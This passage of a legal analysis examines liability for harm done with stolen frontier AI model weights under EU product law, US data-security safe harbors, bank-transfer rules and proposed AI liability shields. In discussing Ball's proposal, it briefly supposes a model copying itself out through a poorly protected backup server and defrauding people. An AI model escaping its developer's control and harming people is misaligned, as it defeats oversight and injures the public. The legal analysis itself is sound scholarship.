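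The Directive makes proof easier for claimants. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product violated a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This second presumption again resembles negligence per se, except that the manufacturer may rebut it.

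A departure from the Code of Practice would not trigger this presumption, because the Code is voluntary. A breach of Article 55(1)(d) might trigger it if the court regarded a developer's duty to guard its model as a safety requirement for the product. In that dispute, a developer that had complied with a harmonised standard could rely on the AI Act's presumption of conformity to answer the allegation that it had broken the Act. The claimant could still try to prove a defect in another way.

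Compliance with safety rules does not create the opposite presumption, that a product is safe. A manufacturer has a defense if it proves the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements", but only if the law required the feature that made the product unsafe. Suppose a statute required developers to give inspectors access to a model through a particular interface, and a flaw in that interface made the model unsafe. The developer could use the defense if the law left it no safer way to comply. It could not use the defense merely because it had met every rule and the rules were too lenient. Following a voluntary standard would not count as complying with a legal requirement.

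A different defense applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time. This might help a developer if the defect was a previously unknown kind of vulnerability, but not if outside researchers had already described it and the developer's own staff had missed it. Member states may exclude the defense in some circumstances.

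The Directive also bars member states from adopting more lenient rules, and neither a contract nor national law can limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a thief's, does not reduce that liability either. A national safe harbor for developers that follow a security code could therefore cover negligence claims, but not claims under the Directive.

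### Was the stolen model ever on the market?

A developer whose unreleased model was stolen has a more basic defense. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer does not supply a model when someone steals it.

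The Court of Justice read the 1985 directive in the same way. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid made in a hospital pharmacy. The hospital argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, but it lost because it had used the fluid to treat a patient. The Court explained, however, that the defense covers cases in which someone other than the producer causes a product to leave the manufacturing process. A thief who takes the weights of a model still in training fits that description well.

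The defense is weaker if the developer was already using the model. Under the new Directive, a company puts a product into service when it first uses it commercially in the Union without having placed it on the market. A manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use. A developer may therefore have put an unreleased model into service if its engineers in Dublin used it to write code, but probably not if only its staff in California used it.

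The position is also uncertain when thieves copy a model that customers already use over the internet. The developer has placed something on the market, and the claimant can argue that the stolen weights are the same software. The developer can reply that it never supplied this particular copy, and that customers received access to a monitored service rather than the weights themselves. EU product law usually applies the term "placing on the market" to each individual item, which favors the developer, but the idea of an individual item makes less sense for software than for physical goods.

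Even if the claimant wins that argument, the thief may have created the defect. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it marketed the product. This defense does not cover defects in software that remains within the manufacturer's control, but a developer cannot update the thief's copy or prevent changes to it. If the thief removed the model's safeguards and offered the altered version commercially, the thief would count as the manufacturer of that version, but a victim who cannot find the thief could not collect damages from them.

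### What the Union left to national law

Most victims of a weight theft would therefore need a claim based on fault, which the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law. In September 2022 the Commission tried to harmonise part of that law by proposing an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

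The proposal might not have helped claimants much after a theft. A claimant would still have had to prove that the developer was careless and that the model's output led to the injury. The presumption would have covered only the link between the carelessness and the output, and it is unclear whether poor storage "influences" a stolen model's later output in the sense the proposal required.

Without common rules, the outcome can depend on where the victim lives, because the law of the country where the damage occurs generally governs such claims. Suppose a fraudster used the same stolen model to empty the bank accounts of one person in Lyon and another in Munich. The French victim could sue the developer under a general fault rule that covers financial loss. The German victim could not use section 823(1), which does not cover purely financial loss, and might have to argue that Article 55 was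 a protective statute.

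## Data security laws that make compliance a defense

In negligence cases, American and European courts can generally find that a company should have done more than a code required. Several American states have restricted that power in cases about stolen personal data by letting a company that followed a recognized security framework defeat certain claims or limit what it pays. Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018, and most later ones copy parts of it. They are the closest existing models for a safe harbor for AI developers, but a person injured with a stolen model would usually sue over something other than personal data.

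### The Ohio Data Protection Act

The Act, codified in the Ohio Revised Code as *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, does not require any company to improve its security. A company that wants the Act's protection must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity program containing administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as rules on who may approve access, encryption, and locks on the server room. The Ohio State Bar Association stresses that the company must have been complying with its program at the time of the breach.

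The program must also "reasonably conform" to a framework on the Act's list. The list includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework, more detailed NIST publications, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. A company may combine several of these. A hospital or bank can instead rely on the federal security rules that already bind it. A company that relies on the payment card industry's standard must also conform to a general framework.

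The size of the program depends on the company's size and complexity, the nature of its activities, the sensitivity of the information, the cost and availability of security tools, and the company's resources. A dental practice and a national insurer could therefore both qualify with very different programs.

A company that meets these conditions has an affirmative defense to any tort claim, brought under Ohio law or in an Ohio court, that inadequate security led to a breach of personal information. If its program also protects "restricted information", meaning other data that could identify someone and expose them to fraud, the defense covers breaches of that data too. The defense applies only to tort claims, so a customer could still sue for breach of a contractual promise to keep data safe.

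When the publisher of a framework revises it, Ohio gives companies one year to conform to the new version. The current version of ISO/IEC 27001 was published in October 2022, and certified companies had until October 2025 to move to it. In early 2024, a company could therefore have held a valid certificate for the old version even though Ohio's deadline had passed months earlier. Connecticut allows only six months. Texas avoids this problem by allowing one year or until the date set in the new standard, whichever is later.

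### What counts as conforming

The Bar Association points out that the Act does not explain how a company can prove that its program reasonably conforms. According to the law firm ZwillGen, NIST has no standard process for certifying compliance with its framework, so a company that chose it can't simply rely on a certificate as proof.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which takes action against companies for unfair or deceptive security practices, has raised a more basic difficulty. In a 2016 post on its website, *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the FTC*, the FTC lawyer Andrea Arias wrote that "there's really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework.'" A company uses the framework to describe its present security, choose a target and plan how to reach it. The framework lists desirable results, such as protecting stored data, but each company decides how strong the protection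 should be, so two companies could both use it diligently and end up with very different security.

Ohio's answer is presumably the word "reasonably", which brings back much of the uncertainty that the defense was supposed to remove. A jury deciding whether a company's target was reasonable would have to consider the sensitivity of the data and the cost of better tools, which is close to deciding whether the company was negligent. The defense still changes the case, because the burden of proof moves to the company and the jury considers the security program as a whole rather than one missing precaution. For example, a company that meets all but one of the 110 requirements in the 2020 version of NIST's Special Publication 800-171 might still reasonably conform even if thieves get in through that one gap, whereas in a negligence case the argument would be about the gap.

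The defense doesn't bind the FTC, because the agency enforces a federal statute and does not sue in tort. As Arias described it, the FTC considers whether security was reasonable given the sensitivity and volume of the data, the size and complexity of the company's operations, and the cost of available tools. Ohio's law lists nearly the same factors, but the FTC uses them to decide whether a company broke the law, and it can find a violation even if the company followed a framework.

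Failing to adopt a framework on Ohio's list can also count against a company elsewhere. In 2016 California's attorney general said that a company lacked reasonable security if it had not adopted all the Center for Internet Security's controls that applied to it. The law firm Locke Lord (2018) contrasted this "reverse safe harbor" with Ohio's law. Omitting the controls counted against a company in California, but adopting them did not guarantee that its security would be considered reasonable.

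### Other states' designs

| State and year of enactment | What the company must show | What it gains | What specifically removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | A defense to tort claims over personal data | No separate exception |
| Utah, 2021 | A similar program, or one that meets the statute's own description | A defense to claims about security, response and notification | Ignoring a known threat that leads to the breach |
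| Connecticut, 2021 | A program that conforms to a listed framework | No punitive damages | Gross negligence, or wilful or wanton conduct |
| Iowa, 2023 | A program that reasonably conforms, with a test based on spending | A defense to tort claims over personal data | No separate exception |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Nothing about its security | No liability in class actions | Gross negligence, or willful and wanton misconduct |
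| Texas, 2025 | Fewer than 250 employees and a program suited to its size | No punitive damages | No separate exception |

Under Utah's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021), a company loses the defense, even if it followed its security framework, if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. But a risk assessment done to improve security does not count as notice. The legislature apparently wanted companies to look for weaknesses without fear of losing the defense over what they found.

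That exception could protect a company that deserves to lose, such as the developer that ignored its testers' report on the poorly protected backup server. If the server held personal data and the test counted as a "risk assessment", the developer might keep its defense in Utah. A claimant would answer that the testers did more than assess risk, because they demonstrated a specific attack. The claimant would have an easier argument if an outside researcher had sent the warning.

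Under the Iowa Code's *Tort Liability — Cybersecurity Programs*, a company's cybersecurity program is large enough if it costs at least as much to run as the company's "maximum probable loss". To find that figure, the company multiplies the possible damage by its probability and takes the greatest result that could reasonably occur. Suppose one kind of breach would cause $50 million of damage and has a 2% chance, while another would cause $5 million and has a 10% chance. The results are $1 million and $500,000, so a program that costs $1 million to run is large enough.

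Iowa's test compares the cost of the whole program with the largest expected loss, whereas Hand's formula weighs precautions one at a time. A company could therefore pass Iowa's test by spending $1 million on products that barely work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Iowa Legislation Creates Cybersecurity Safe Harbor* (2023), a law firm's analysis, finds that Iowa appears to give businesses more discretion over the size of their programs. That discretion may be even wider, because under another clause a company satisfies "all requirements" of the section if its program reasonably conforms to a framework. Read literally, that clause makes the spending test unnecessary.

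Connecticut's bill was originally closer to Ohio's law. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Connecticut Cybersecurity Bill Prohibiting Punitive Damages for Businesses Advances in State* reports that an earlier version contained an affirmative defense. The enacted law, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Miscellaneous Provisions*, only bars punitive damages and does not change the attorney general's powers or the rules on class actions. The bar adds little protection, because Connecticut courts generally award punitive damages only for reckless, intentional or wanton wrongdoing, and the law's exception for gross negligence and wilful or wanton conduct covers most of the same cases.

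Texas has no such exception, so its bar on punitive damages could matter more. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), enacted as SB 2610, bases the required program on a company's number of employees. A company with fewer than 20 needs only simplified measures, including password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 must meet a basic set of the Center for Internet Security's controls, and one with 100 to 249 must conform to a full framework. Headcount is easy to check but a poor measure of risk, since a company with fifteen employees can hold millions of medical records. The law does not change the company's ordinary duty of care, so a victim can still recover full compensation.

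The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 991* (2024) shields a private organization from class action liability over a "cybersecurity event" unless it caused the event through gross negligence or willful and wanton misconduct. The protection does not depend on compliance, so a company with no security program receives the same protection as one with an excellent program, provided that its failings fall short of gross negligence. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, describes the threshold as a significant obstacle for claimants. A person suing alone still has to prove only ordinary negligence, but few people will sue alone over a small loss, and class actions exist largely for such losses.

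Florida nearly enacted the broadest protection of all. A bill that its legislature passed in 2024 would have freed companies and local governments from liability for a cybersecurity incident if they proved that they had substantially complied with the state's notification rules and had a security program that substantially aligned with a recognized framework. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill in June 2024, objecting that such broad protection for merely substantial compliance would encourage companies to do the minimum and could make Floridians' data less secure. He also feared that consumers would have inadequate recourse after a breach. He suggested that interested parties work with the state's cybersecurity advisory council on an alternative.

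Oklahoma's amended breach notification law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, shields a company from civil penalties under that law if it used reasonable safeguards and gave the required notice. The protection is mainly against action by the state rather than claims by victims.

### Few decisions so far

Courts have said little about any of these laws. The Counsel Stack legal database lists two related cases, both from 2025, for the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), and neither appears to have settled what counts as a conforming program.

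In *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), lottery players sued the state's lottery commission in the Court of Claims of Ohio after a breach that may have exposed their personal information. They argued that Ohio's safe harbor statute implied that companies and agencies had a duty to be careful, because the legislature would not otherwise have created a defense to claims about careless security. Judge David Cain rejected the argument because the statute expressly creates no private right to sue. The ruling may matter less to private companies, since he dismissed the negligence claims partly because of special limits on suing the state. But it suggests that a claimant cannot use a safe harbor to establish the duty of care that a negligence claim requires.

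The other case concerns CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services, which handled data for other companies' employees. Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal court in Ohio dismissed several of the employees' claims but let the negligence claim continue. An affirmative defense seldom ends a case that early, because the company must first prove facts about its own program. A company that wants to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, and not just win it, may therefore gain less from Ohio's law than the word "defense" suggests. The defense could still help the company negotiate a cheaper settlement, which would leave no published decision.

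### Security procedures for bank transfers

Courts have much more experience with an older rule about fraudulent bank transfers. Under Section 4A-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, the bank normally bears the loss from a payment order that the customer did not authorize. But the loss can shift to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can shift the loss back by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff, systems or other sources under its control.

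A judge, not a jury, decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. Under the official comments, the procedure need not be the best available. If the customer refuses a commercially reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by orders sent under a weaker one, the law treats the weaker one as commercially reasonable.

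In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank lost even though it had bought a security system designed to satisfy official guidance. In May 2009, thieves used the login details of Patco, a construction company in Maine, to send about $589,000 from its account over several days. The bank blocked or recovered all but about $345,000. Its software gave each transaction a risk score out of 1,000. Patco's scores usually ranged from 10 to 214, and the first fraudulent payment scored 790, but nobody at the bank was monitoring the scores.

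Federal banking regulators had warned in 2005 guidance that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk transactions. The bank had added security questions and other checks, but it had also lowered the amount that triggered the questions from $100,000 to $1, so Patco's staff had to answer them for practically every payment. This gave software that secretly records keystrokes many more chances to capture the answers. The trial court ruled for the bank, but the federal appeals court reversed. It held that the procedure as a whole was not commercially reasonable, because the bank had increased the risk from that software, knew that fraud using it was growing, and neither monitored the warnings nor alerted customers to them. The court sent other issues back for trial, and the bank later settled by repaying the loss with interest.

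The bank won in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014). Thieves sent $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, to a bank in Cyprus. BancorpSouth used passwords and recognized customers' computers, and it had offered "dual control", which requires a second employee to approve each payment. Choice Escrow declined in writing. A few months before the theft, the company asked the bank about limiting foreign transfers because it had heard of a scam. The bank recommended dual control again, and the company declined again, saying it often had only one person in the office.

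The appeals court relied on the same 2005 guidance and found that the bank's procedure, which included the option of dual control, was commercially reasonable. Choice Escrow had refused that option, so it bore the loss. The guidance helped a bank that had offered protection suited to its customer, but not a bank that had installed the recommended kind of system and run it badly. A court applying Ohio's law could draw the same distinction, because the law requires a company to comply with its security program as well as write it.

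Section 4A-202 is less useful as a guide to liability for harm to strangers. A business customer agrees to the bank's security procedure and can often choose a stronger one, so courts can fairly give some weight to that choice. A person injured by someone using stolen model weights had no chance to ask the developer for stronger security, such as dual control.

### A stolen model under the data security laws

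Most of these laws would not apply to a claim by someone injured with a stolen model. Ohio's defense covers claims about a data breach "concerning personal information" or restricted information. Suppose that criminals copy a developer's weights and use the model to attack a factory, injuring a worker. The worker would complain that careless security let the criminals obtain a dangerous tool, not that it exposed anyone's personal data. Ohio's definition of a data breach mentions a risk of "other fraud to person or property", but the breach must also compromise personal or restricted information. Utah, Connecticut and Texas also tie their protection to personal data.

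If a thief extracted medical details that the model had memorized, and the patient sued over the exposure, the defense might well apply. It would not necessarily cover the factory worker's claim, because the worker's injury has nothing to do with those details. Similarly, if the thieves copied customer records during the same intrusion, the developer might have a defense against the customers' claims but not the worker's.

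Iowa's text offers the developer a slightly better argument. Its definition of a data breach covers any electronic records that a company protects, and includes a risk of "other injury or damage to person or property", which describes the theft of a dangerous model quite well. But the defense requires the breach to concern personal or restricted information. Restricted information in Iowa includes information linked to a business, so a developer might argue that its weights qualify because they are linked to the developer. This is a strained reading of a definition aimed at identity theft and fraud. The definition also excludes encrypted information, so a developer that had properly encrypted its weights would, oddly, have more trouble using the defense than one that had not.

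Tennessee's law is the most likely to apply to weight theft. It defines a "cybersecurity event" to include unauthorized access to an information system, whether or not the intruder takes personal data. CLM, an organization for insurance claims professionals, quotes the law as defining such a system as a set of electronic resources organized for handling "electronic nonpublic information", or a specialized system such as one that controls industrial equipment. A network that held both weights and customer accounts would probably qualify, but an isolated cluster holding only weights might not. If thousands of fraud victims brought a class action in Tennessee over a stolen model, the developer could argue that the action resulted from a cybersecurity event and that the victims must therefore prove at least gross negligence. The factory worker, suing alone, would not have to prove that.

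A legislature that wanted to protect frontier developers would therefore have to write a new law, as the drafters of some AI bills have tried to do. Replacing "personal information" with "model weights" in Ohio's Act would not be enough, because the general frameworks on Ohio's list do not specify how to stop a well-funded attacker from copying weights, and a developer could choose the one that suited it best. Ohio's fifth factor, the resources available to the company, would also need changing. It makes sense for a dental practice, but it could let a developer with a dangerous model and little money defend a small security program by arguing that it could afford nothing better.

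## Proposed liability protection for frontier AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that address the security of model weights. Under all three, a developer that complies can still face a victim's lawsuit. Several proposals would protect developers from such claims if an outside body certified them, or if they merely published certain documents. Most of these proposals seem to be written for cases where a customer misuses a model, not where someone steals one, so it is often unclear whether the protection would apply after a theft.

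### What three states require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework for their frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by outsiders or insiders. These developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, but the requirements to have a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit begin only on 1 January 2028.

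SB 315 does not specify how strong the security must be. A developer that promises modest protection and provides it has complied, so a clean audit does not establish that the developer's promises were adequate, only that it kept them. The audit report could still matter in court, because the auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. SB 315 exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, but it does not bar a judge from ordering the developer to give its copy to a claimant.

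California's SB 53 has nearly the same wording on weights and has applied since January 2026. The AI legislation database AGORA reproduces the law in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. An amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) brought it close to California's law, and the legislative tracking service LegiPlex dates the amendment's enactment to 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, with the mandatory audit as Illinois's main addition.

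All three statutes provide that their duties are "cumulative" with existing duties and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer therefore can't argue that complying with one of them is enough to satisfy its duty of care to a victim, though compliance remains evidence of care, as it has been since *Ives*.

A victim can't sue for a violation of the framework duty either. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws also expressly rule out a private right of action. A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and offer the violation as evidence. Another provision of New York's RAISE Act preserves a developer's ability to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. After a theft, the developer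 would blame the thief, but the provision doesn't turn that argument into a defense.

Under the reporting rules in all three laws, a theft of weights is in itself a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copy a model in March and nobody is hurt until August, the theft may not become reportable until August. A person injured in August could not claim that the developer broke the reporting rule by staying silent for five months, but could argue that a careful developer would have warned the authorities anyway.

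### Four proposals compared

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, gives the most developed argument for protecting developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer that chose to meet one body's standards would gain a safe harbor. California's SB 813, Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offered protection on different terms.

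| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who checks | What it gains | What removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2025 | Meet a licensed private body's standards | The private body, at least once a year | No tort liability for misuse of its model by others | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence; loss of certification; loss of the private body's license |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Have its model certified | A private body chosen by the attorney general | A defense to claims for injury and property damage | Loss of certification before the injury |
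| SB 813, May 2025 | Have its model certified | A private body | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Proof that the developer was careless |
| SB 3444, 2026 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol until release | No outside body | No liability for certain catastrophes | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Publish technical documents and tell professionals about known limitations | No outside body | No liability for errors when a professional uses the product to serve a client | Recklessness or willful misconduct; failure to keep the documents up to date |

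The RISE Act is the proposal least relevant to theft. It is meant to protect developers when a professional uses AI to serve a client, such as when a doctor relies on a mistaken AI diagnosis, on the theory that a trained professional should check the answer. Someone who attacks a factory with a stolen model is not serving a client, so the Act would not protect the developer from an injured worker's claim. Congress has not passed the bill.

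### Ball's case for a safe harbor

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If someone uses the telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks the same should apply to technology that will underlie much of the economy. Negligence law usually limits liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably foresee, but because people use intelligence in almost everything they do, Ball doubts that any misuse of a human-level AI would count as unforeseeable.

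Ball also criticizes the courts. He writes that by most estimates only about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches victims, and that juries award very different amounts for similar injuries. Lawyers have a reason to sue the richest company involved, which will often be the AI developer, regardless of who was most to blame. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months while it competes with China.

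Courts can already limit liability for foreseeable crimes through rules such as those on duty and causation, so a developer would not have to pay for everything that people do with its model. The compensation figure is a fair criticism of lawsuits, but it does not support this remedy. Ball contrasts the courts with the federal vaccine injury program, which delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims. His outline includes no such fund, so victims who could not find the person who misused the model would probably receive nothing.

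Ball's concern about uncertainty is more persuasive. Nobody knows what a jury would consider reasonable security for model weights, and a developer could plan more easily around a published standard. But a standard can reduce that uncertainty even if compliance is only evidence of care. Ball also acknowledges that courts have an advantage in adapting the law to harms as they appear.

### Is a thief a "user"?

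Whether Ball's proposal would protect a certified developer after a theft depends on which of his phrases a legislature adopted. His abstract refers to "customer misuse", most of the paper to "user misuse", and the outline of the proposal to "misuse by others". A thief is not a customer and is a user only in the sense of running the model, but is certainly one of the "others". A statute that followed the outline would therefore protect the developer, while one that followed the abstract would not.

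Ball's reasons support the narrower wording. He accepts that a power company should pay if its badly maintained lines cause a fire, and that Google should pay if its negligence causes a data center to explode. In both cases the company failed to look after something under its own control. A developer that leaves its weights on a poorly protected server has failed in the same way, whereas one whose customer commits fraud may have done nothing wrong.

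Ball would also keep developers liable if a model they were using themselves escaped from its secure environment and harmed outsiders. For example, a developer would be liable if its model copied itself out through a badly protected backup server and started defrauding people. But if a thief copied the model from that server to commit the same fraud, the broad wording would protect the developer, even though it had made the same mistake.

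A defender of the broad wording could reply that the private body would already have examined the server, because its standards cover security as well as safety. An expert's inspection before the theft would then replace a jury's judgment after it. This is reasonable if the inspection is thorough, but a yearly audit can miss a great deal at a company that changes its systems every week. The exception for gross negligence would probably apply to a developer that ignored its testers' warning about the server, but not to one that forgot to close a former contractor's account.

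Ball suggests some milder versions of the safe harbor. One would cover only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Another would give developers only a rebuttable presumption for every claim, though he expects some developers would then decline to take part.

A per-incident limit works poorly for stolen weights because a thief can sell copies. If sixty gangs bought the model and each destroyed $20 million of equipment, the total damage would be $1.2 billion, but no single attack would come near the limit. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the losses from one theft together.

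Ball expects some private bodies to be tempted to attract developers with easy standards. Under his proposal, if the commission revoked a body's license for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid a lax body, but a developer with excellent security could lose its safe harbor because of a competitor's failure. The commission might hesitate to revoke a license, especially if most of the industry used the same body.

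### How California's bill changed

SB 813, introduced by Sen. McNerney in 2025, was an early attempt to turn ideas of this kind into law. According to his office, the standards would be public and voluntary, and developers that obtained certification would be eligible for legal protections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March version as providing "civil immunity". The bill's official summary, reproduced by LegiPlex, more precisely calls the protection an affirmative defense. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield".

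The defense applied to personal injury and property damage "caused by" an AI model that was certified "at the time of the plaintiffs injuries". It was not limited to harm caused by users, so a developer could have invoked it after a theft. A claimant would have argued that the thief's copy was no longer the certified model, particularly if the thief had removed its safeguards, and the summary does not resolve that dispute.

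The timing was a worse problem because the defense depended on whether the developer was certified when the victim was hurt, while a theft case depends on how well it protected the weights when they were stolen. A developer with poor security could have lost its weights in April, improved its systems, obtained certification in June, and had the defense against a claim over an attack in July. A developer that was certified in April but lost its certificate in June because of the theft would not have had the defense, even if its security in April had been better. A drafter who had theft in mind would have required certification on the date of the theft.

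In May 2025 the defense was reduced to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A claimant could have challenged that presumption with the developer's own test reports or evidence of a weakness the certifying body had missed. The Judiciary Committee had approved the bill by ten votes to none, but it stalled in committee on 23 May, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

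A later version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, called the private bodies "independent verification organizations" and assigned a new state commission to designate them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the law sets out how these organizations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors.

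A compliance assessment is meant to check whether a developer meets the standards, not to excuse the developer in court. Unless a statute expressly gives a favorable assessment more force, a judge would treat it as evidence of care, like any other outside audit.

### Illinois's shield for catastrophes

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have had nearly the opposite effect of SB 315, despite their similar names. It provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol before releasing the model, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions would have been protected even if its ordinary carelessness had caused the harm.

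A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Neither definition requires a user, so the shield could have applied to harm caused with a stolen model. If terrorists stole a model and used it to build a biological weapon that killed 100 people, the developer would have been protected even if its security was careless. But if thieves used the model to attack a power grid, the shield would not have applied if they directed each step themselves, however much damage they did. It might have applied if they gave the model a target and left it to work alone. The developer's liability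 would thus have depended on how closely the thieves supervised the attack, which is unrelated to how well the developer guarded its weights.

Even more strangely, the size requirement would have let one worker injured in a factory attack sue for negligence, but not the families of 100 people killed by a weapon. Catastrophes may warrant separate treatment, since the losses from a single one could exceed any insurance policy and perhaps bankrupt the developer. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, fear of lawsuits left vaccine manufacturers and many others unable to afford insurance. But a legislature could address that problem by capping what a developer must pay or by creating a public fund. SB 3444 did neither, so the largest losses would have fallen on the victims.

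The conditions for protection were also easy to meet. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's practices, including how it secured unreleased weights. The proposal set no minimum level of security, and a developer had to explain whether it would use outside assessors but did not have to use any. The developer had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, this would have let a developer relax its security the day after release and keep its protection if thieves stole the weights a year later.

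A developer whose model was stolen before release could not yet have published the transparency report, which was due at release. It might still have qualified for protection if the model's risks did not differ materially from those of a model the developer had already evaluated, because the bill waived both documents in that case.

The bill also made it easier for a developer that already had a similar protocol to qualify for protection. The developer could agree "to be bound by" the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the legal basis for the Code of Practice. That agreement could have defeated a claim for 100 deaths in Illinois, although following the Code in Europe does not create a presumption that a developer obeyed the AI Act. The bill did not expressly require the developer to keep its commitments. It also accepted compliance with another state's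 similar framework, so a developer might have used its compliance with California's SB 53 as a defense in Illinois, even though SB 53 itself leaves victims' remedies intact.

In April 2026, *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a column on Illinois politics, reproduced a WIRED report that OpenAI was supporting SB 3444. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. By May, OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a later edition of the column (Miller, 2026). The company said it had testified for the bill because it wanted consistent rules across the country, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for approval.

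SB 3444, which proposed a broad liability shield, went to a Senate committee on 18 February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), and was still there in April. SB 315, which preserves existing remedies, became law in July with the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Because Illinois considered the shield but enacted SB 315, a developer could hardly persuade an Illinois judge that the legislature meant compliance to settle a negligence claim.

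### Liability however careful the developer was

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has proposed a model bill that any state could adopt. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, however careful they had been. Compliance with security standards would therefore be irrelevant to liability in those cases.

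The bill covers 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Losses can accumulate over twelve months, so the sixty attacks that fell below Ball's limit would together exceed the bill's threshold. The single factory worker's injury would not meet it, but the bill preserves negligence claims, and the developer's compliance would be evidence in the worker's case.

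Tsalidis gives three main reasons: no victim could absorb losses on this scale, reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger, and a few companies profit from creating it. American courts have long applied the same reasoning to activities such as blasting. The second reason applies well to weight theft, because a foreign intelligence service may defeat every reasonable precaution. A negligence claim would then fail, but the developer would still be liable under this bill.

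The bill may not cover theft, despite its broad language. It makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", with no exception for crime. But it declares "development, training, and release" to be the abnormally dangerous activity, and a developer whose weights are stolen has not released them. The bill also has a special clause on published weights but none on stolen weights. The developer could argue that the drafter considered how weights leave a company and chose to cover only publication.

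An older case, *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), would help the claimant. Thieves broke into an explosives storage site in Alaska and detonated what remained to conceal the theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the company that stored the explosives strictly liable for the damage, even though the thieves had set them off deliberately. A court could reason that model weights are dangerous for similar reasons and that theft is one of the main risks of keeping them. The comparison is imperfect because the explosion happened at the site soon after the break-in, while a stolen model might cause harm years later in another country.

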